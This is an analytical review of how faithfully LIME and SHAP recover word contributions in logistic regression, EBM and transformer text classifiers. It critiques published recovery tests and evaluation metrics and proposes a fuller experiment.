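Mardaoui and Garreau tested their formulas on a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a Yelp review with all three words, LIME gave "food" the largest coefficient and the other two smaller positive ones, as the formulas predict. Deleting "about" from this review would not change the rule's output, because "food" alone satisfies the rule. The positive score for "about" comes entirely from altered copies of the review that lack "food".

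Pair terms in an EBM cause the same difficulty, and an average baseline adds another. According to Enouen and Liu, the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its features, but only after separating out the part that each feature explains alone. Suppose a pair term adds −2.0 when a review contains both "not" and "good". If "not" occurs in 50% of reviews and "good" independently occurs in 40%, the term averages −0.4.

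| Known words | Expected value of the pair term |
|---|---|
| None | −0.4 |
| "not" | −0.8 |
| "good" | −1.0 |
| Both | −2.0 |

Averaging over the two orders gives −0.7 for "not" and −0.9 for "good". With an empty text as the baseline, both words would get −1.0. The pair term is the same in both cases, and the model contains neither division of credit between the words.

Explaining feature columns instead of words solves the problem for bigrams, because SHAP can then switch off "not good" while leaving "not" and "good" on. No real text has that combination of features, but a logistic regression can still score it. A pair term in an EBM has no column of its own, so it remains an interaction, and a transformer has no n-gram columns. A recovery test on columns therefore doesn't establish how an explainer behaves when it removes words.

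### A test on hospital notes

Naylor and colleagues' recovery test uses hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The notes simulate the information doctors have at admission. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 81.07%, the EBM 76.50%, and BigBird, a transformer for long texts, 83.59%.

For one patient's note, SHAP's top features for the logistic regression matched the model's own list, except that SHAP had "coumadin", a blood thinner, instead of "numbertoken", which stands for any number in the text. LIME's list shared only "intubated" and "unrespons" with the model's own. SHAP was also closer than LIME to the EBM's own list.

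Even SHAP's one mismatch may not be an error. Logistic regression contributions are usually raw, whereas SHAP's are centred, meaning that a word's average contribution is subtracted. Nearly every hospital note contains numbers, so "numbertoken" could make a large raw contribution in this note but a small centred one, because it contributes about as much in the other notes. SHAP's top list would then correctly omit the word, and the next word would move up. Centring the model's contributions before comparing the lists would show whether this explains the mismatch.

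LIME's poor result is harder to explain. Naylor and colleagues conclude that it falls short on tasks with so many features. Another possible reason is that they used the InterpretML package, whose version of LIME is for tables. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), this version divides each column's values into four bins at the quartiles, draws new values at random, and records only whether each new value falls in the same bin as the original. It then fits a linear model to these records. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that when the model being explained is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own and unused features get zero, again without feature selection.

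This procedure works poorly on a TF-IDF column. When more than 99% of the values are zero, all three quartiles are zero, so the bins can record little more than whether the word is present. Tabular LIME also scores absent words. Suppose a word adds 2.0 to the log-odds when it occurs but is in only one note in a thousand. In a note without it, SHAP scores the word at −0.002, whereas tabular LIME compares absence with presence and can score it close to −2.0. With thousands of absent words, such scores could push the words that do occur out of the top list. If that happened, the result is weak evidence about the text version of LIME, which scores only words in the document.

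This comparison provides limited evidence because it covers a single note and includes no LIME or SHAP explanation of the transformer. Naylor and colleagues explained BigBird with saliency and integrated gradients, which use the network's internal derivatives.

### When a metric prefers the estimate to the truth

Naylor and colleagues also scored the explanations with two automatic metrics, infidelity (on 100 notes) and local Lipschitz (on 35 notes). Lower scores are supposed to be better on both.

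| Model | Explanation | Infidelity | Local Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Exact | 0.00192 | 1.84 |
| Logistic regression | SHAP | 0.00184 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 0.00195 | 1.08 |
| EBM | Exact | 0.00359 | 2.10 |
| EBM | SHAP | 0.00333 | 0.40 |
| EBM | LIME | 0.00348 | 0.67 |

SHAP has lower infidelity than the exact explanation for both models, and even LIME does for the EBM. No estimate can be closer to the model's contributions than the contributions themselves, so infidelity must measure something other than closeness to those contributions.

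The definition shows what. Infidelity adds random noise to the input and checks whether the attributions predict the change in output. If the noise in feature j is n_j and its attribution is a_j, infidelity is the average of

(Σ n_j a_j − change in output)².

Adding noise n_j to each word's value changes the log-odds of a logistic regression by Σ n_j w_j. Infidelity is therefore zero when the attributions equal the weights, w_j, but not when they equal the contributions, w_j x_j. Suppose a word has a weight of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.1, so its contribution is 0.2. Noise of 0.05 raises the log-odds by 0.1, but multiplying the noise by the contribution predicts a rise of only 0.01. Noise also gives absent words nonzero values, which changes the output, but their contributions are zero and so predict no change.

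Most of the vocabulary is absent from any one note, so absent words should account for nearly all of the infidelity. An explanation that gave every word a score of zero would then do almost as well as the exact one. This fits the results, in which the three explanations of the logistic regression are within 6% of each other. Such small differences are not evidence that one explainer recovers contributions better than another.

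Naylor and colleagues measured stability with the local Lipschitz metric. They replaced about a tenth of each note's words with similar ones, then divided the change in the explanation by the change in the input. The exact explanations were the least stable, with values more than four times as high as SHAP's. When a word with a large weight is replaced, its contribution disappears, so a faithful explanation has to change too. Choosing an explainer by this metric would therefore favour one that changes too little.

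BigBird's gradient explanations had far higher infidelity (0.034 and 0.064), which Naylor and colleagues take as evidence that its explanations are worse. This conclusion needs other support, because the infidelity metric does not identify the right answer where it is known.

### Tables of numbers and the choice of zero

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues ran a much larger recovery test on 20 tabular datasets. They gave both explainers the log-odds and 5,000 samples, and compared absolute scores by Spearman correlation. For logistic regression, the average correlation was 0.50 for LIME and 0.40 for SHAP. SHAP's correlations ranged from 0.90 on banknote data to −0.30 on insurance data.

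These numbers are strikingly low, since recovery should in theory be exact here. But the test uses raw contributions, w_j x_j, as the "true" scores, while SHAP estimates centred ones, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a model has a weight of 0.1 per year of age, the average age is 48 and someone is 50. The raw contribution of age is 0.1 × 50 = 5.0, and the centred one is 0.1 × (50 − 48) = 0.2. Both are correct, but age may rank at the top by its raw contribution and near the bottom by its centred one.

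Raw contributions also depend on where a scale starts. If age were measured from 48 instead of from birth, the intercept would adjust to keep every prediction the same, but the raw contribution would fall from 5.0 to 0.2. The centred contribution would not change. This could be one reason agreement depended so heavily on how Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues rescaled the features before training, although rescaling hardly affected accuracy.

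| Rescaling | LIME | SHAP | Permutation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Smallest value 0, largest 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Median 0, interquartile range 1 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

In the main experiment, they centred numerical features at zero, which makes raw and centred contributions equal if SHAP's baseline is the training average. They coded categories as 0 or 1 without centring them, so baseline differences should matter mostly in datasets with categories. SHAP did well on several purely numerical datasets, including banknotes (0.90), Pima Indians (0.86) and Iris (0.79), and badly on some with many categories, such as Adult (0.22) and Titanic (0.25).

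Spambase, a dataset of numerical email features that are mostly word frequencies, is an important exception to this pattern. SHAP's correlation there was only 0.24, against 0.61 for LIME. The baseline also cannot explain why SHAP's average was the same under the first two kinds of rescaling. On tables with many features, one possible cause is feature selection within SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer switched off KernelSHAP's L1 penalty in their tests because it would have removed far too many features.

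The table's result for the permutation method is another reason for caution. This method replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in output. For a linear model, that average is w_j(x̄_j − x_j), the centred contribution with its sign reversed. Every feature in the banknote data is numerical and has a mean of zero, so the absolute value of that average should equal the "true" score and the correlation should be 1. The reported correlation is 0.78. The calculation apparently differed from the written definitions, which may have affected the results for LIME and SHAP too. Their low averages are therefore weak evidence that either method fails on linear models.

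The problem in the age example does not arise for text with presence features and masked-text SHAP, because raw contributions and SHAP scores then both use the word's absence as their baseline.

### Correcting for the baseline

Carmichael and Scheirer did correct for SHAP's baseline, by adding the average of each true contribution back to the SHAP score. They trained additive models on three tabular datasets, covering house prices, criminal reoffending and home loans, and measured error by cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity). For models made of smooth curves, the error was at most 0.003 for SHAP but between 0.71 and 0.95 for LIME. For additive neural networks, it was 0.001 for SHAP and between 0.06 and 0.19 for LIME.

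The derivation predicts SHAP's result. Adding the same averages to both lists can make them look more alike by this measure, so subtracting the averages from the true contributions would have made the test stricter. But SHAP also did better than LIME on the paper's artificial models by Euclidean distance, which does not change when the same averages are added to both lists.

LIME's large errors partly reflect another difference in definition. Carmichael and Scheirer switched off the bins, so LIME fitted a straight line near each feature's value. They then multiplied the line's slope, which measures how much a small change in the feature would matter, by the value. This works for a linear model, but for a curve the result generally differs from the curve's height, which is how much the feature added. If a curve adds +0.6 and is flat at that point, the slope is zero and so is LIME's score.

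Text LIME avoids this problem because it compares a word's presence with its absence. For an EBM with presence features and no pair terms, LIME's coefficient for word j is f_j(1) − f_j(0), the word's full effect, so the 0.71–0.95 errors should not carry over to such models.

This study's findings on interactions probably do carry over to text models. Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 artificial models with known formulas. If a term used two features, they compared it with the sum of the explainer's scores for those features, so the explainer was not penalized for how it divided the term between them. Every explainer's errors still grew as the models gained more features and more complex interactions, though SHAP's errors were the lowest throughout. Text models have far more features than most tables, and text models with n-grams have thousands of interactions between words.

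### Recovering a global ranking

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used an EBM to estimate who had ever had a heart attack among 442,067 people in a US health survey. They tested whether LIME and KernelSHAP recovered the EBM's global feature ranking by comparing their rankings with its exact feature importances.

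| Explainer | Explained model | Samples | Kendall correlation with the EBM's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | EBM | 25 | 0.724 |
| KernelSHAP | EBM | 500 | 0.870 |
| LIME | EBM | All sizes tested | About 0.626 |
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost | 10,000 | 0.884 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.870 means that about 93% of feature pairs are in the same order, and 0.626 means about 81%. LIME's top ten had a Jaccard similarity of 0.45 with the exact top ten, which means the two lists shared about six features, although Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe this as getting roughly half of the strongest features wrong. With 37 features in the main version of the survey data, two random lists of ten would share between two and three on average.

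The sample sizes reported for KernelSHAP probably count the people whose predictions were explained, not altered copies of one person's answers. Bin Tareaf and colleagues use the same scale for TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees that does not need to sample subsets of features. KernelSHAP's improvement with larger samples may therefore not come from more accurate estimates for each person. If the sample sizes do count people, even the EBM's exact contributions would give an imperfect ranking when averaged over only 25 of them. About a third of such samples would include no one with a medical condition that affects 4% of respondents.

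More people would not necessarily bring KernelSHAP to 1. The EBM lists its pair terms separately, whereas SHAP adds their effects to the scores of single features. In this model, sex acts partly through pairs with age, general health and smoking, so its SHAP importance can differ from the importance of its single-feature term even when both are exact.

LIME did not improve, which suggests a systematic difference as well. Bin Tareaf and colleagues coded categories as whole numbers for LIME. If LIME treated those codes as quantities, state 40 would count as twice state 20. This problem does not arise with features that record whether a word is present.

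The last row of the table compares two models. XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees, made predictions that correlated at about 0.99 with the EBM's. Its SHAP ranking was slightly closer to the EBM's exact ranking than KernelSHAP's ranking of the EBM itself was. A comparison between two models can therefore show more agreement than a recovery test, and high agreement between models does not show that the explainer was accurate.

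The warning about small samples applies more strongly to text, because most n-grams occur in very few documents, while almost every person has a survey answer. If a word is in 0.1% of reviews, a sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of missing it. If it does, the explainer would give the word no global importance, even if it were exact for every review in the sample. Comparing the explainer's global scores with the sparse model's exact contributions, averaged over the same 500 reviews, would remove this source of disagreement.

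### Separating the causes of a mismatch

These experiments mix several causes that call for different responses. The table lists them for text models.

| Cause | Typical sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Scores change with the random seed or the choice of documents | Repeat with more altered texts, and use the same documents for both lists |
| Scale | Scores are too large or small by a common factor, or shrink in confident predictions | Explain log-odds and compare rankings as well as sizes |
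| Baseline | Common words move down the list and absent words get scores | Convert both lists to raw or both to centred contributions |
| Feature selection | Many scores are exactly zero | Request all words and switch off penalties that remove features |
| Interactions | A word's score depends on which other words remain | Run the explainer on columns, or compare phrases as units |

Sampling error and feature selection make the explainer's scores less accurate, and a user can reduce both. A difference in scale or baseline usually means that both sets of scores are correct but measure different things. Interactions are harder to deal with, because a list with one score per word cannot separately show an effect that depends on two words. Dividing TF-IDF rows by their length is partly a scale problem and partly an interaction problem, since it multiplies LIME's scores by a common factor but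 can change the order of SHAP's.

A researcher can separate these causes by adding them one at a time, starting with a logistic regression over single words with presence features. The explainer gets the log-odds, replaces removed words with a placeholder that has no weight, and returns a score for every word. SHAP's baseline is a fully masked text. Both methods should then reproduce the weights almost exactly, apart from the effect of LIME's small ridge penalty, and a larger discrepancy points to a mistake in the code. The researcher can then switch to TF-IDF values, add bigrams, and finally restore the default settings, recording how much agreement falls at each step. The last figure shows how much disagreement the method produces even when both lists describe the same model, which matters when someone uses the same settings to explain a transformer.

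## How far explanations of transformers agree with sparse models, and why they differ

A transformer has no exact word contributions to check against, so researchers compare its LIME and SHAP scores with the word weights of a simpler model. Published comparisons find agreement that is usually better than chance but far from complete. Some of the mismatch comes from the explainers, and the rest comes from differences between the models, because a transformer can weight a word differently depending on the words around it.

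### Top words from linear models to BERT

Lai and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They used 12,000 Yelp reviews, sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), and 1,200 reviews for the task of telling genuine TripAdvisor reviews from fakes written by paid workers. Their simplest model was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up word weights like a logistic regression but sets them to make the gap between the two classes as wide as possible. They also trained XGBoost, BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes a text word by word. Each model had a "built-in" measure of word importance.

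| Model | Yelp | SST | Fake reviews | Built-in importance of a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 92.3% | 80.8% | 86.3% | Size of its weight |
| XGBoost | 88.8% | 75.9% | 83.4% | Average fall in training error when a tree splits on it |
| LSTM with attention | 93.9% | 82.6% | 88.4% | Average attention it receives |
| BERT | 95.5% | 92.2% | 90.9% | Attention it receives from the start marker in the last layer |

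One study ranked the words in each review by built-in importance, by LIME and by SHAP, then measured the Jaccard similarity between different models' top words. With all three methods, the SVM and XGBoost had top words more similar to each other's than to those of the neural networks. On SST, the top one or two words by built-in importance for XGBoost and the LSTM overlapped less than randomly chosen words would.

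The models looked more alike when word importance was measured with LIME than with the models' built-in importance. Lai and colleagues illustrate this with the top ten words for one Yelp review of a burrito restaurant.

| Lists compared | Shared words | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SVM and XGBoost, built-in | 6 | 0.43 |
| SVM and XGBoost, LIME | 7 | 0.54 |
| SVM and BERT, built-in | 1 | 0.05 |
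| SVM and BERT, LIME | 3 | 0.18 |
| SVM built-in and BERT LIME | 2 | 0.11 |
| SVM built-in and SVM LIME | 5 | 0.33 |

The review has about 57 different words and punctuation marks, so two random lists of ten would share 1.8 items on average, and about a quarter of random pairs would share three or more. The three words that LIME lists for both the SVM and BERT ("and", "fresh" and "favorite") are therefore weak evidence of agreement in this review.

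In the small recovery test in the last row of the table, LIME finds only half of the SVM's own top words. One likely reason is that LIME received only labels from the SVM, but real probabilities from BERT. This may also account for some of the difference between LIME's results for the two models.

Built-in importance has a bigger problem, since it measures something different in each model. Attention shows how much one token's vector draws on another's, and a token can receive plenty of attention without affecting the label. BERT's built-in list for the burrito review, for example, starts with a full stop. Low similarity between the built-in lists of BERT and the SVM is therefore poor evidence that the two models use different words. LIME measures the effect of deleting a word in every model, and Lai and colleagues think this is why its explanations are more similar across models.

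Their SHAP results are harder to interpret because they used a different program for each type of model. The one for neural networks uses the network's gradients instead of masking words. Most pairs of methods applied to the same model agreed better than chance, but pairs involving SHAP on BERT did not. We can infer little from this about the version of SHAP that masks words.

On SST, two models' top words were generally more similar when the models agreed on the label. On the fake reviews, the top words of the SVM and the LSTM were less similar when the models agreed, whichever method produced the lists, and the same was true for LIME on Yelp. Redundancy could explain the lower similarity, since a clearly positive review contains many positive words and two models can both label it correctly while relying on different ones.

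Similarity also fell as texts got longer, partly because chance overlap is lower in long texts.

### Rank correlations on film reviews

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, report numbers for a closer match to the comparison between a transformer and a sparse model. They ran LIME and SHAP on three small transformers that classify IMDb film reviews, and compared the scores with word weights from naive Bayes, a simple additive classifier. Naive Bayes takes each word's weight directly from counts:

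w = ln[(occurrences in positive reviews + 40) / (occurrences in negative reviews + 40)].

Adding 40 to both counts keeps the scores of rare words close to zero. A word that occurs three times in positive reviews and never in negative ones gets only ln(43/40) = 0.07, while a word with 300 positive and 100 negative occurrences gets ln(340/140) = 0.89.

The next table gives the average Spearman correlation between the word scores and the naive Bayes weights. It also gives a deletion score (higher is better), which measures how far the transformer's score for the predicted class falls as the words with the highest attributions are removed.

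| Transformer | Accuracy | LIME, correlation | SHAP, correlation | LIME, deletion | SHAP, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 88% | 0.691 | 0.619 | 0.838 | 0.864 |
| BERT | 90% | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| GPT-2 | 74% | 0.213 | 0.560 | 0.479 | 0.859 |

GPT-2 is a transformer in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. LIME's correlation on it is very low, mainly because LIME missed most of the words that mattered to the model. SHAP reached 0.560 on the same model, and deleting SHAP's top words changed GPT-2's predictions far more than deleting LIME's. Without the last two columns, LIME's low correlation could be mistaken for evidence that GPT-2 relies on unusual words.

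On the other two transformers, LIME agreed with naive Bayes more than SHAP did, but LIME's deletion score was slightly lower than SHAP's on DistilBERT and about the same on BERT. Agreement with a sparse model is therefore a poor way to choose between explainers. An explainer could even agree more with the sparse model because it misses how the transformer differs from a word list.

Leemann and colleagues used two-layer versions of the models, trained on 5,000 reviews. They measured accuracy on 100 test reviews, so each figure could easily be off by several points. The correlations come from 50 or 100 reviews (the paper gives both numbers). Full-sized models with more training might agree with naive Bayes more or less than these small ones do.

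Unlike logistic regression, naive Bayes calculates each weight separately, so it doesn't adjust the weight of "entirely" for how often the word comes before "predictable". Its weights are close to a list of associations in the data. A correlation of 0.6 shows that the transformers' attributions broadly follow those associations, but their correlation with a logistic regression's weights could be different.

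The highest correlation possible is also unclear, because Leemann and colleagues did not retrain the transformers to see how well explanations from copies of the same model agree. In Bogaert and colleagues' experiment on French news, explanations from retrained transformers correlated at 0.42 at best, which would limit the expected correlation with a fixed word list to roughly √0.42, or 0.65. Their task and explainer were different, so this is only a rough guide, but a correlation of 0.6 might be close to the maximum.

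### Why a transformer's score is not a sum of word weights

Leemann and colleagues argue that some disagreement is unavoidable because a transformer cannot represent an additive model. Their proof considers a text that repeats one word. In an additive model with intercept b, where "perfect" has a weight of w, a text with k copies of "perfect" scores

b + kw,

so each extra copy adds w.

An attention layer takes a weighted average instead. It gives each token j a value vector vⱼ and an attention weight αⱼ, and passes on

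Σ αⱼvⱼ, where Σ αⱼ = 1.

If a text consists of k copies of "perfect" and the model has no information about positions, all the value vectors equal the same v and every attention weight is 1/k. The weighted average is then k × (1/k) × v = v for any k. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input and returns the same score. An additive model adds w to the score for each copy, so the two models can agree for every k only if w is zero.

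Adding layers does not remove this limitation, because all the tokens leave the first layer with the same vector, so the same argument applies to every later layer. The proof also covers additive models that give a word different weights in different positions. The only exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

Leemann and colleagues give an example from a real four-layer BERT model. The table shows its log-odds for five short texts and the closest fit from two additive models.

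| Text | BERT | Additive, with a weight for each word and position | Additive, with a weight for each word's presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | −2.6 | 0.0 |

In the third column, a second "perfect" must have a weight of zero, because it leaves the score at 2.5. "Worst perfect" should therefore score the same as "worst" alone, −2.6, but BERT returns 0, so no choice of weights fits all of these scores. (The paper gives +2.6 as the additive prediction, which is the result for "perfect worst".)

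The last column, which is not in the paper, shows a model that records only whether a word is present, with an intercept of −0.1 and weights of +2.6 for "perfect" and −2.5 for "worst". This model fits all five scores to within 0.1. Repeating a word doesn't change its output either, so neither the example nor the proof rules out a logistic regression with presence features, the simplest sparse text model.

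Other evidence does suggest that BERT departs from such a model. Leemann and colleagues gave a BERT model trained on IMDb two pieces of text, first separately and then joined. BERT's log-odds for the joined text did not equal the sum of its log-odds for the two pieces, while a naive Bayes model's did.

### Giving each word two scores

Since one weight per word doesn't fit, Leemann and colleagues propose the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM), which gives each word two. The value v is the log-odds of a text that contains only that word. The importance s determines how much the word counts when there are others:

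log-odds = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ).

The score is a weighted average of the values. With equal importance, the score for "worst perfect" is half of −2.6 plus half of 2.5, or −0.05, close to BERT's 0. A word can also have a clear value but little importance. In one film review, "the" had a positive value, but its importance was so low that other words easily outweighed it.

To fit SLALOM, the program runs the transformer on altered texts, as LIME does, and looks for the values and importances that best reproduce the transformer's outputs. If the transformer followed SLALOM exactly, running it once on each word alone would give the values, and running it once more on nearly every word, paired with another, would give the importances.

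An average behaves differently from a sum even when nothing in the text is negated. Suppose "great" has a value of 3, "decent" has a value of 1, and both are equally important. A review with both words scores 2. Removing "decent" raises the score to 3, so this mildly positive word lowers the review's score. If an empty text scores 0, the Shapley values are 2 for "great" and 0 for "decent". A logistic regression would probably give "decent" a positive weight in every review. The two explanations would then disagree, although both models treat "decent" as mild praise.

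Leemann and colleagues also combine SLALOM's two scores into a single ranking by multiplying v by e^s. This ranking misses the effect on "decent" because it leaves out F, the score of the whole text. The exact effect of slightly increasing a word's presence is α(v − F), so a word with a positive value lowers the score if its value is below F.

SLALOM was fitted in two ways, one using random pairs of words from the review and the other using nearly complete reviews with up to five tokens removed. The values from word pairs correlated with naive Bayes at 0.692 on DistilBERT, 0.619 on BERT and 0.618 on GPT-2. Those from nearly complete reviews correlated at 0.602, 0.475 and 0.467. These results suggest that context reduces agreement, since the transformers behaved more like a list of word weights when they saw only two words at a time. Some of the drop may be noise, though, because removing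 up to five tokens from a long review changes the output little, which makes the values hard to estimate.

### How far the proof reaches

The proof does not directly apply to BERT as people use it, because BERT adds a start marker to every text. If the marker and each copy of "perfect" receive equal attention, one copy has a weight of 1/2, two copies have a total weight of 2/3 and three have 3/4. The average therefore changes with the number of copies, so later parts of the network could, in principle, count them. BERT also adds information about each token's position, which the proof leaves out.

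Leemann and colleagues respond that recovering a sum from the average is highly non-linear, and that a network of realistic size cannot do it for every possible text because there are far more possible texts than input–output pairs it can store. This argument is weak because an additive function has one weight per word, so a network does not have to memorise the answer for each text.

The experiments by Leemann and colleagues are better evidence. They generated texts from ten words with known weights, such as +1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst", and sampled each text's label using the sum of its word weights as the log-odds. They then trained transformers on this data, with start markers and position information where the architecture uses them. The transformers gave almost the same output however often "perfect" was repeated, while ordinary fully connected networks came much closer to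 the correct straight-line increase. They also ran SHAP on the repeated texts. Each copy of "perfect" should have scored 1.5, but for BERT and GPT-2 the scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

However, texts that contain only "perfect" are very unlike the training data, where the word made up a twentieth of all tokens. On ordinary texts made from the same ten words, a sum of word weights predicted the transformers' log-odds with a mean squared error between 0.20 and 0.51, depending on the model and its number of layers. SLALOM's error was lower for every model, between 0.07 and 0.28. The true log-odds in this dataset have a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs varied by a similar amount, a sum of word weights would leave at most about a tenth of the variation unexplained.

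The proof shows that no fixed set of weights can reproduce a transformer's output on every text. It applies even less to local explanations, because LIME and SHAP fit new weights for each text. Those weights only have to approximate the transformer's output on that text and its shortened versions.

How well they can do so depends on how much of the text is missing. Suppose a transformer scores a review by averaging the values of 100 equally important words. If 50 words have a value of 5 and 50 have a value of −1, the review scores 2.

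| Negative words removed | Actual rise in the score | Rise predicted by adding up single removals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 3.00 | 1.52 |

An additive explanation is nearly right for small changes to this review but badly wrong for large ones. LIME with a narrow bandwidth relies mostly on copies of the review with few words removed, while SHAP also gives a lot of weight to copies with almost all words removed. The two methods can therefore give the same words different scores even without sampling error.

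Leemann and colleagues measured this kind of error on real reviews by removing up to ten tokens and using each explanation to predict how the transformer's output would change. The version of SLALOM fitted to reviews with up to five tokens missing had up to 70% less error than the next best method, and LIME and SHAP had more error than either. But those reviews are very similar to the test cases, whereas standard LIME is fitted to reviews missing anywhere from one word to all of them. Fitting an additive model to the same reviews as SLALOM would show how much of the improvement comes from SLALOM's formula.

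### Negation, context and paraphrase

SLALOM cannot represent negation because it scores a text as a weighted average of its token values, which must lie between the smallest and largest of those values. If "not" scores −0.4 and "good" scores +1.2 on their own, no choice of importances can give "not good" a score of −1.2. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM scores individual tokens and does not cover phrases.

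A logistic regression can represent "not good" if it has a term for that bigram, but the bigram does not occur in "not a very good film". A transformer can still connect the two words. If it does, SHAP would give "good" a low or negative score in this phrase, while the logistic regression would give it the same positive contribution as in "a very good film". An explainable boosting machine (EBM) with a pair term for "not" and "good" would cover this phrase, but the term would also apply to sentences in which the two words are unrelated.

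Context can change a word's effect without any negation. *Explainable detection of depression in Arabic tweets* compares logistic regression coefficients with SHAP scores for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. One word had a positive SHAP score in some tweets and a negative one in others, depending on the surrounding text, while the logistic regression gave it a single coefficient. Transformers have at least as much freedom as random forests to vary a word's effect. In Lai and colleagues' study, the neural networks' top words also varied more across the corpus than those of the SVM and XGBoost.

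This variation limits how well a sparse model can match a transformer. A logistic regression over single words with presence features gives a word the same contribution in every review that contains it, so it can match differences between words but not between uses of the same word. If h is the share of the variance in the transformer's attributions that lies between words, the correlation between the two models' attributions over all word occurrences in a corpus cannot exceed √h. If h is 0.5, for example, the maximum is 0.71. A researcher could calculate this limit from the transformer's attributions without training a sparse model.

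Explanations can also differ when both models treat a complaint as negative but only the transformer recognises a particular wording of it. Suppose a review calls a plot "hackneyed", and the word occurs in only two training reviews. The sparse model probably has no term for it, so its contribution is zero. The transformer learned the word from large amounts of general text before fine-tuning, and may treat it much like "predictable". SHAP might then put "hackneyed" at the top of the transformer's list.

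Editing the text can show whether the models differ because of context or paraphrase. Replacing "hackneyed" with "predictable" should change the sparse model's score considerably and the transformer's very little. Moving "not" further from "good" without changing the meaning should have the same effect if the sparse model relies on bigrams.

### Scoring pairs and phrases

An explainer can measure an interaction directly instead of dividing it between words. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, define the interaction of features i and j as

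Iᵢⱼ = f(i and j) − f(i) − f(j) + f(neither),

where each f is the model's average output when only those features are known. In the review "not good", the four outputs of the logistic regression are −1.2, −0.4, +1.2 and 0, which gives

−1.2 + 0.4 − 1.2 + 0 = −2.0.

This equals the weight of the bigram. If a transformer returns −1.6 for "not good", −0.3 for "not", +1.5 for "good" and 0 for neither, its interaction is −2.8. Comparing this with the sparse model's −2.0 shows that both models rely on the combination, without first having to decide how to divide the bigram's weight between the two words.

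Gosiewska and Biecek show how unreliable explanations can be without pair scores. They trained a random forest to predict survival on the Titanic and explained its prediction for a two-year-old boy in second class, whom it gave a 96% chance of survival. LIME scored his age at −0.16 and SHAP scored it at +0.41. Adding the features one at a time shows why such scores are unstable. When ticket class came before age, second class lowered his chance of survival by about 7 percentage points. When age came first, second class raised it by 48 points, because he was now being compared with other children, most of whom travelled in third class.

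Scoring every pair takes more computing. A 100-word review has 4,950 pairs, so removing each pair once needs about as many model runs as one LIME explanation with default settings. Reading the result is the harder problem, since most of the scores will be close to zero.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes two alternatives to single-token scores. One is a matrix of scores for pairs of tokens, and the other scores interactions between spans of several words. In its fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence, though neither occurrence means much alone.

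Spans also suit a comparison with n-gram models. One can mask "lacks energy" in the transformer's input and compare the change in its output with the total contribution of the terms the sparse model loses when the phrase is removed. This avoids dividing a bigram's contribution between its words, but one still has to choose the spans and use the same ones for both models.

### The experiment that is still missing

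No published study appears to compare LIME or SHAP scores for a transformer with the exact contributions of a logistic regression or EBM over n-grams for both single texts and a whole corpus, though several make similar comparisons.

Naylor and colleagues trained a logistic regression, an EBM and a transformer on the same hospital notes, but ran LIME and SHAP only on the simpler models. Shanto and colleagues applied SHAP to an SVM and to transformers on IMDb, and reported that words such as "excellent" and "boring" mattered to both, but they did not calculate an agreement score. In a student project, *Interpreting NLP Models*, Shi and Mao (2025) applied LIME and SHAP to BERT and a logistic regression for tweets. *AI Explainability in Classifying Political Speeches and Interviews* also covers logistic regression, BERT and SHAP. Patil (2025), in *Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning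 Completeness in Large Language Models*, uses logistic regression as the reference, but compares it with explanations that language models write in prose.

Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022), in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, came closest to a global comparison. They trained a logistic regression over n-grams of one to three words and a DistilBERT model to recognise articles from unreliable news sources, and applied SHAP to both. They built a global SHAP ranking only for the logistic regression, because DistilBERT has no built-in ranking to compare with and explaining every article would have taken too much computation. The SHAP ranking shared at most 59% of its top features with the ranking by coefficients, and only 35–40% when they compared longer lists.

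Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP missed important features, especially the names of news outlets such as "breitbart" and "cnn". But their SHAP ranking averaged over all articles, which favoured common words like "but" and "in", whereas a coefficient does not depend on how often a feature occurs. Averaging the model's exact contributions in the same way might have produced much the same list.

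A complete experiment could use the IMDb reviews, shortened to fit the transformer's input limit, and a second task such as sorting news by topic, where negation matters less. It would need a logistic regression over single words, another over n-grams of up to three words, an EBM with pair terms, and five copies of a transformer fine-tuned with different seeds. LIME and SHAP would explain the log-odds of every model, with whole words as units and the same placeholder for removed words. Six comparisons would separate the possible causes of disagreement.

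| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse model's contributions and the explainer's scores for that model | Error from the explainer and its settings |
| Sparse model's contributions and the explainer's scores for the transformer | Agreement between the two kinds of explanation |
| Explainer's scores for both models | Difference between the models under one method |
| Explainer's scores for two copies of the transformer | The highest agreement one could expect |
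| Sparse model's contributions and shuffled scores | Agreement by chance |
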